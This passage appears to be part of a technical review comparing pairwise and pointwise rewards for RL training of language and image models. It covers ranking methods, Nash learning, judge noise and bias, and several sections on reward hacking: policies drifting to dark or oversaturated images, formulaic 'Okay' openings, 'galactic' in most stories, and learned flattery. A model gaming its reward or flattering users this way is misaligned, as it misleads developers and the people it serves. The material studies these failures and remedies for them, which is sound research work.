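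Deviations like this make rankings depend on the reference opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each in turn as the only opponent, and only four models kept the same place in every ranking. Methods that reward a policy for beating a single reference have the same weakness. A round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena than a single reference did. After correcting for length, the rank correlation was 96.4% instead of 95.0%. Part of that gain may come from using many more comparisons.

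### Random errors and real disagreements

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce a cycle. Suppose it weighs three criteria and prefers whichever answer is better on at least two. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on style; and C, A, B on brevity. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one, even though each criterion alone gives a consistent order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea of several underlying orders to language models.

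*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) separates inconsistency from random variation more carefully than a count of cycles can. Language models chose between pairs of short stories about violations of moral principles, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers compared the choice probabilities with three statistical models of transitive choice, which allow answers to vary. The choices often fitted no single ranking of moral principles. Moral dilemmas may produce more real conflict than ordinary writing tasks, so we can't infer from this result how common such conflict is in reward data.

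Liu and colleagues treat cycles as random errors and remove them before training. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), compares every pair in the group and looks for an order that contradicts as few verdicts as possible. It discards the verdicts that contradict this order and rewards each answer with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In a larger group, the other matches can show which verdict is out of place, but in the earlier four-answer example they don't. TCR would have to break the cycle arbitrarily, giving B, C and D rewards of 0, −1 and −2 in some order, whereas a win rate gives them equal rewards.

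Gupta and Kumar tested a similar fix by comparing the rankings it gave eight summarisation systems with human rankings. The fix matched the human ranking better than win rates did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two. Each difference was one swapped pair out of 28.

Liu and colleagues trained policies with both TCR and Elo rewards, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 49.1 before training, 52.0 after training with Elo and 52.9 after training with TCR, each with a margin of error of about one point. On WritingBench, TCR led Elo by 8.56 to 8.32, well outside the reported margins of error of 0.05 or less. An 8-billion-parameter policy showed similar differences. But in groups without a cycle, TCR gives the same advantages as a win rate, so its lead over Elo may come partly from the spacing of the rewards rather than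 from removing cycles.

### Whether the gaps mean anything

Even when ratings fit the results perfectly, the gap between two answers' ratings measures how reliably judges prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If every judge notices a spelling mistake, an otherwise identical answer without it wins every time and gets a much higher rating. If half the judges miss a dangerous error in medical advice and choose at random, the correct answer wins only 75% of the time, so its rating lead is smaller even though the error matters far more.

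Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence. They measure a reward model's error by how often its ranking of two answers sampled from the policy disagrees with the true preference, counting half a disagreement when only the ranking or only the true preference is a tie. Any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves this error unchanged. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N achieves close to the best possible win rate. An earlier analysis that found best-of-N suboptimal measured average true reward instead of win rate.

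These two aims can conflict sharply. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a true value of 100, and the rest have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reward model that orders the ordinary answers perfectly but ranks the exceptional ones last gets 2% of pairs wrong. When it picks the best of ten answers, its choice beats a random answer about 90% of the time, compared with 91% for a perfect model. But the average value of its choice is 0.9, compared with 10.4 for the perfect model.

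Sriraman and Block prove that a loss like this can occur even when the pairwise error is small. The loss matters only if the value of 100 refers to something real, such as money saved or patients cured. In that case, developers need to measure the value directly, because comparisons alone won't reveal it.

### What a policy maximises when it competes with itself

GRPO normally uses the gaps between rewards, but in groups of two the advantages are always 1 and −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the policy then maximises the following quantity, apart from the penalty for leaving the reference model:

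2 × P(an answer from the new policy beats one from the current policy) − 1

In very large groups, it maximises the new policy's average reward minus the current policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the current rewards. Their analysis assumes that an answer's reward doesn't depend on the rest of the group, which is not true of a win rate. In a large group, however, an answer's win rate approaches its probability of beating a random answer from the current policy. Substituting that probability for the reward gives:

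(P(new policy beats current policy) − ½) / (standard deviation of win rates)

In both cases, the policy learns to beat its current self. This differs from maximising a fixed rating, because the opponent changes with every update. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer, whose win rates against each other match those of the three Go programs in the table above, and a match between two answers of the same kind counts as half a win for each. If the policy writes each kind equally often, the "policy network" kind wins 60% of its matches, the "value network" kind 53% and the "Zen" kind 37%, so training favours the "policy network" kind. Once that kind makes up 60% of the answers and the others 20% each, the "value network" kind has the highest win rate, 60% compared with 56% for the "policy network" kind, and training begins to favour it instead.

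The win rates are equal only when the policy answers "value network" 62.5% of the time, "Zen" 25% and "policy network" 12.5%. This mix is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no other policy can beat it more than half the time. "Policy network" has the smallest share even though it has the highest Elo rating of the three. Ordinary training may circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

Vojnovic and Yun also examine how strongly the reference model constrains the policy when only two answers are possible. With groups of two, this constraint weakens as the reward favours one answer more reliably. For very large groups, they give a minimum probability for the favoured answer that depends only on the size of the penalty, not on how strong the preference is. With a common default penalty of 0.04, the reward may largely override the reference model.

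### Nash learning and self-play

Some methods aim for the equilibrium directly, so they need no single score per answer. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. They then look for a policy that performs best against itself, with a penalty β for moving away from the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun give the form of the solution, alongside the one for ordinary reward maximisation:

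Nash learning: π(o) ∝ π_ref(o) × exp(P(o beats π) / β)

Reward model: π(o) ∝ π_ref(o) × exp(r(o) / β)

Here π(o) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer o, and π_ref(o) is the reference model's probability. Unlike win probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, Bradley-Terry rewards have no upper limit. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and β is 0.1. If people always prefer the first answer, the policy trained with Nash learning gives it 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry rewards would be infinite, so the reward-model policy would give the first answer every time, however large the penalty.

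The penalised game has a unique equilibrium, and Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to it in theory. At each step, the policy competes against a mixture of itself and the reference model, so generating the opponent's answers requires running both models. The preference model also has to process two answers for each comparison. Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on text summarisation, using a preference model trained on human comparisons and a language model to judge the results.

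*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) introduces a simpler method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). SPO rewards each trajectory with its win rate against others from the same policy, as Pref-GRPO does, and Swamy and colleagues justify this in theory for preferences that form cycles. Because both sides of the game are identical, one policy can play both roles, so no separate opponent needs training. On simulated control tasks in which a program supplied the preferences, SPO learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model and also handled cyclic preferences.

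SPO avoids Nash-MD's mixed opponent, but it needs several trajectories per prompt and many comparisons among them. Guarantees for this kind of self-play usually apply to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers normally deploy the last one. Nash-MD's guarantee applies to the last policy, but only for the penalised game and under idealised updates.

An equilibrium also has limits as a goal. A policy can win at least half of all its matches and still give bad answers, since this win rate shows only that the judge doesn't consistently prefer an alternative. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium can require the policy to choose at random between different kinds of answer to the same question. Randomizing makes sense against an opponent who adapts, but a user who wants consistent advice may not want it.

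## Judge noise and reward hacking

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts also learns from the judge's mistakes. Some mistakes are random and change each time the judge sees the same answer. Others are biases, such as a preference for confident wording, which push verdicts in a consistent direction. The main argument for comparing answers instead of scoring them separately concerns random errors. As a policy improves, its answers become so similar that noise hides the differences between their separate scores. Reward hacking depends more on bias, and the evidence that comparisons help with bias is mixed.

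### How close scores become large advantages

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. The standard deviation is 0.0071, so GRPO gives the lowest and highest answers advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would give the same advantages. A gap of 0.02 therefore influences the policy as much as a gap of 0.6.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. They point out that the policy gradient contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. But this factor multiplies the scores' differences from the group's average, which shrink along with σ. As the scores converge, updates therefore neither grow nor shrink, even when the scores contain little except noise.

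Zhang and colleagues, who call the problem "discriminative collapse", treat each score as a true value plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 0.10, they account for 99% of the variance in the scores. If later answers are more alike and their true values have a standard deviation of only 0.005, the true values account for 20% of the variance and noise for the other 80%. Standardisation gives the advantages in both groups the same spread.

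On one training prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated scores for a single trajectory varied about as much as the scores of different trajectories. The scores of different trajectories include the same noise, so little of their variation can come from real differences in quality. One prompt is not enough to tell how common this is. Repeated scoring also reveals only random noise. It would miss a bias such as always adding a point for length, because the bias would raise every repeated score by the same amount.

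Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a group counts relative to others, but not how much of its update is noise, because the division enlarges real differences and noise equally. Removing the division is one simple remedy, since the group with a gap of 0.02 would then count one-thirtieth as much as the group with a gap of 0.6.

Averaging repeated scores is another way to reduce judge noise. In ArenaRL's seeded knockout for eight trajectories, the judge compares 14 pairs in both orders, so it reads 56 trajectories in total, counting repeats. With the same amount of reading, it could score each trajectory separately seven times. If the errors are independent, averaging seven scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 2.6. In the example above, real differences would then account for 64% of the variance instead of 20%. Zhang and colleagues do not report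 this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the problem they could have solved without a tournament.

### When comparing is less noisy than scoring

Zhao and colleagues give a condition under which a direct comparison orders two answers more reliably than two separate scores. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ_abs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ_abs. They assume that a direct comparison involves one noisy estimate of the difference, with a standard deviation of σ_comp. Comparing is then more reliable if:

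σ_comp < √2 × σ_abs

For example, suppose two answers differ in true quality by 1, and σ_abs is also 1. Separate scores put them in the right order 76% of the time. A direct comparison is right 84% of the time if σ_comp is 1, but only 69% if σ_comp is 2. The condition assumes that neither method is biased.

Zhao and colleagues tested the condition on 1,086 pieces of creative writing. Two experts rated each piece from 1 to 5, and a third reviewed the ratings. Qwen3-14B, the judge from the Elo-Evolve training runs, scored each piece five times and compared pieces in pairs. Its scores barely followed the experts' ratings, rising by only 0.028 for each additional point from the experts. The experts' ratings explained 0.3% of the variation in the judge's scores.

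To express the scoring noise in units of expert ratings, Zhao and colleagues divided it by this slope:

√2 × 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7

They report 35.65, presumably from unrounded figures. For pairs one expert point apart, they estimated a comparison noise of 7.85, 4.5 times lower.

The table gives their results for all four gaps. The last column, calculated from the noise of 35.65, shows how often separate scores would give the right order.

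| Gap in expert rating | Pairs | Comparison noise | Correct when compared | Correct from separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 7.85 | 55.1% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 209 | 5.80 | 63.5% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 8.13 | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 | 53 | 25.53 | 56.2% | 54.5% |

At a gap of 1, the 4.5-fold noise reduction raises accuracy by four percentage points, and the judge is still close to guessing. At a gap of 4, where comparing should be easiest, the noise is only 1.4 times lower. If the statistical model were right, the comparison noise would be the same at every gap. The last row may be due to chance, since it contains only 53 pairs.

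The figure of 4.5 is also very uncertain because it comes from dividing by a slope close to zero. With 1,086 pieces, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.002 to 0.058. A slope at the upper end would make comparisons about twice as precise as scores, and a slope of zero would make the ratio infinite. The experiment still shows that this judge's separate scores were almost useless for creative writing.

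Much of what Zhao and colleagues call noise is consistent disagreement with the experts, which scoring each piece more times would not remove. The published variances imply that they averaged each piece's five scores before fitting the slope, and less than half of the variance left after the fit comes from differences between repeated scores. The experiment also doesn't explain Elo-Evolve's results against pointwise GRPO, because that baseline didn't use Qwen3-14B's scores.

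### Do comparisons need fewer samples?

Zhao and colleagues also claim that reaching a ranking error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons or 1/ε² scores. For an error of 1%, that would be roughly 100 comparisons or 10,000 scores, ignoring constants. They cite classic works on learning theory but give no proof for preference data.

In learning theory, a learner needs about 1/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best available rule's error rate if that rule fits every label perfectly. If the labels are noisy and no rule fits them all, it needs about 1/ε² in the worst case. Intermediate rates are possible when close calls are rare. Comparisons reach the 1/ε rate only if the judge hardly ever makes mistakes, and the same judge's scores might then be very accurate too.

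AI judges' verdicts on close pairs are noisy. If a judge picks the better answer 55% of the time, distinguishing it from a coin toss with 95% confidence takes about 380 verdicts. At 52.5%, it takes about 1,540. Halving the judge's edge over chance quadruples the number of verdicts, as the 1/ε² rate predicts. Falahatgar and colleagues' bounds for noisy comparisons also contain 1/ε², and Shah and colleagues found that errors shrink at the same rate for scores and comparisons.

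The claim also has little bearing on Elo-Evolve, because it concerns how much data is needed to learn a ranking, and Zhao and colleagues used a ready-made judge instead of training one.

### Pref-GRPO's image experiments

In a paper from August 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether pairwise comparisons reduce reward hacking in image generation. The figures here come from a later revision. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. In their method, Pref-GRPO, the model UnifiedReward-Think compared every pair of images for each prompt, and each image's win rate was its reward. The baselines used pointwise scores from HPSv2, the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP, or UnifiedReward.

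When UnifiedReward's scores were the reward, they kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, image quality began to collapse around step 160, and the colours became heavily oversaturated. Adding CLIP's scores to HPSv2's reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Wang and colleagues report neither darkening nor oversaturation with Pref-GRPO.

The table includes a control that converts UnifiedReward's pointwise scores into win rates. Wang and colleagues created UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image contains the requested details. GenEval and T2I-CompBench are existing tests of how well images match their prompts. PickScore and Aesthetic measure image quality automatically, and no method used them as a reward.

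| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not given | 22.91 | 6.35 |
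| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO has the best result in every column. It beats UnifiedReward's scores by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, with gains of about 12 points on prompts that require logical reasoning and 13 on prompts that require text in the image. The lead is smaller on the two existing tests, at 3.3 and 1.7 points. The difference may be because the same procedure generated UniGenBench's prompts and the training prompts, though the two sets don't overlap. In a check on 400 details, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

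The evidence of drift comes mainly from the example images, because the automatic quality measures did not detect it. Images from the generator trained on HPSv2 scored higher on PickScore and Aesthetic than those from the untrained generator, even though they were oversaturated. Wang and colleagues do not report human ratings of how dark or oversaturated the images became.

Pref-GRPO also scored higher on UnifiedReward (3.26) than the generator trained to maximise UnifiedReward's scores (3.14). A policy that exploits a reward model should score especially well on that model, so the pointwise run seems to have optimised its reward poorly as well as drifting towards dark images.

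The extra comparisons added an acceptable amount of time in this setting. In a timing test with eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step, versus 3 for pointwise scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The number of requests implies that the model judged each pair only once, so position bias could have affected individual verdicts.

### What the win-rate control isolates

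Pref-GRPO differs from its baselines in both the reward model and how the model's outputs become rewards. The control separates these differences by comparing UnifiedReward's scores for each pair of images and rewarding each image with its win rate. The reward model and its ranking of the images stay the same, and only the spacing of the rewards changes.

Wang and colleagues report that this change alone substantially reduced the dark drift. But it accounts for only 0.7 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead on UniGenBench and 0.9 points of its 3.3-point lead on GenEval. The rest comes from replacing UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think, which generates reasoning before choosing. Judging pairs directly may also help, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the reasoning.

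Wang and colleagues attribute the improved stability to the larger spread of win rates. But GRPO removes this difference, because it rescales both scores and win rates to a standard deviation of 1. In the opening example, the scores 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84 become win rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 if a tie counts as half a win. The advantages are the same for both: 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a tie counts as a win for neither image, and the best image's advantage rises to 1.61.

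Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of outliers, so a dark image with an exceptionally high score would affect the policy less. This could explain the weaker drift. But the darkest image would still win all its comparisons, so the conversion might only slow the drift. Longer runs would help settle this, as would a run that keeps the original scores and caps large advantages. Wang and colleagues argue that a cap would only make the updates smaller, without changing which images are rewarded, but the same objection applies to win rates calculated from biased scores.

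In another experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed each of UnifiedReward-Think's verdicts with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the pointwise baselines. Win rates are robust to this kind of error because random reversals move every image's expected win rate towards one half without changing the order of the images. The experiment shows that Pref-GRPO tolerates random errors, but it doesn't test errors that always favour the same kind of image.

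### Biases in pairwise judging

A comparison cancels a judge's bias only if the bias affects both answers equally. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt one point too many, the extra point doesn't affect which answer wins. If the judge gives extra points for length, the longer answer benefits in every match, and no tournament format will correct that.

A judge's bias toward a certain style matters more as answers become closer in quality. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's taste in style adds an unrelated difference with a standard deviation of 0.3. Style then explains 8% of the variance in the judge's opinions. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.1 while that of style stays the same, style explains 90%. Comparing answers directly may remove random noise from these opinions, but it then ranks the answers mostly by style.

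*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested whether pairwise judging makes such biases worse. The researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

In a second test, the judges compared pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie. The table shows the percentage of flips, averaged over the three kinds of rewriting, and the percentage of ties.

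| Judge | Flips, separate scores | Flips, pairs | Ties, separate scores | Ties, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 32.8 | 84.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 37.8 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2 | 38.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9 | 32.3 | 88.0 | 7.3 |

Rewriting flipped about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The larger judges were no more resistant to it than the smaller ones. In the test with equally good answers, the judges almost always chose a winner when they saw a pair, even though they could declare a tie. These choices make the fixed spread of rank rewards a bigger problem.

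A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because a clearer or more confident answer may be better. Separate scores may also look stable because a scale from 1 to 7 is too coarse to register small changes. A third test partly answers both objections by comparing answers that followed every formatting instruction with answers that broke one to three of them. When neither answer had been rewritten, both methods usually identified the better one. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

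The evidence on length is less direct. Elaborate rewriting flipped 35.2% of pairwise verdicts and 9.3% of verdicts derived from separate scores. But the rewriting instructions called for complex, expert language and did not explicitly call for more words. A test that changed only the length would be more informative about length.

The study doesn't measure position bias, because the researchers judged each pair in both orders and combined the results. They left out GPT models partly because of their strong position bias. Only judges that see several answers at once can have this bias. It is easier to correct than a bias towards length because the policy doesn't control where its answer appears, so random ordering turns position bias into random error. If a judge picks the first answer 20% of the time regardless of quality and is otherwise always right, its accuracy with random ordering is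 90%. A policy can control length and tone, though, and can learn to exploit a judge's preferences about them.

When a judge ranks more than two answers at once, its preference between two of them can depend on the others. In an experiment with two Llama 3 models as judges, replacing one of three answers reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. In a tournament where the judge sees four answers at once, an answer's result may therefore depend on which others are in its group.

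These experiments used prompted language models to evaluate finished answers and did not train a policy. Pref-GRPO's results show that a pairwise reward can still lead to less drift in training than a pointwise one. Together, the studies suggest that comparisons can reduce random noise but also increase the influence of style. Which effect is stronger will depend on the judge.

### When the whole group gets worse

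Comparing answers within a group also cannot reveal a flaw that they all share. Suppose a judge slightly prefers flattering answers. At first, the few answers that flatter the user win more often, so the policy learns to flatter. Once every answer does it, flattery no longer affects which one wins, and the rewards look the same as before. The matches then won't train the policy to stop unless a less flattering answer appears and wins.

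Pointwise GRPO has the same weakness, because it subtracts the group's average before updating the policy. Developers can at least watch the average score during training, but it can mislead them, as when UnifiedReward's average rose while the images got darker. Fixed answers from another model, which Elo-Evolve uses as opponents, are a more stable reference point, but the verdicts still contain the judge's biases. Detecting drift therefore requires a measure independent of the training judge, such as human ratings or an external benchmark.

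### Penalties that change during training

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, proposed a remedy that keeps the usual Bradley-Terry reward model. Their method, Dynalize, looks for behaviour that the reward model seems to favour too much and penalises it during training. The reward for an answer is:

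r = r_RM − λ × (number of penalties that apply)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, and the constant λ is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties gets a reward of 0.4, less than an answer that scores 0.8 and triggers none.

Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, their scores and the current penalties. It looks for suspicious patterns in the answers that training is reinforcing, and can add one penalty at a time for a pattern that appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new answer against the current penalties. The software removes any penalty that no answer triggers in a step. A length limit like Elo-Evolve's is also a penalty, but developers have to think of it in advance.

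Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments, and the writing reward model on human preferences between stories. The table shows scores on external benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for writing. "End" is the average score over checkpoints from the last 50 steps.

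| Task and method | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, end | Reward model's score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, which is clear evidence of reward hacking. Eventually, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the reward model's scores were lower but the benchmark scores were higher.

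These results are also evidence against illusory advantages as a general explanation of reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues subtracted the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, and the policy still exploited the reward model. Omitting the division may reduce the influence of noise, but it doesn't remove the bias.

Stopping training earlier could also achieve part of Dynalize's improvement. In counselling, its final score was 0.15 points above the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone. About half of that lead comes from one of MindEval's five categories, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases. The penalties target such habits directly, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The lead in clinical accuracy was only 0.07 points.

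Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They used the discovered habits to create about 15,000 new preference pairs, added them to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test data was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. When they trained a policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy developed mostly different habits. Having the policy write several replies in a conversation with a simulated patient didn't prevent reward hacking either.

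Dynalize can only penalise behaviour that has already appeared, and the penalty has no effect once every answer in a group shows that behaviour. If all 16 answers to a prompt begin with "Okay", each loses 0.5 points and the group's average falls by 0.5, so the advantages stay the same. Checking every answer also adds computation to training. The experiments include no pairwise rewards, so they don't show whether Dynalize works better than Pref-GRPO's win rates or would work well with them.
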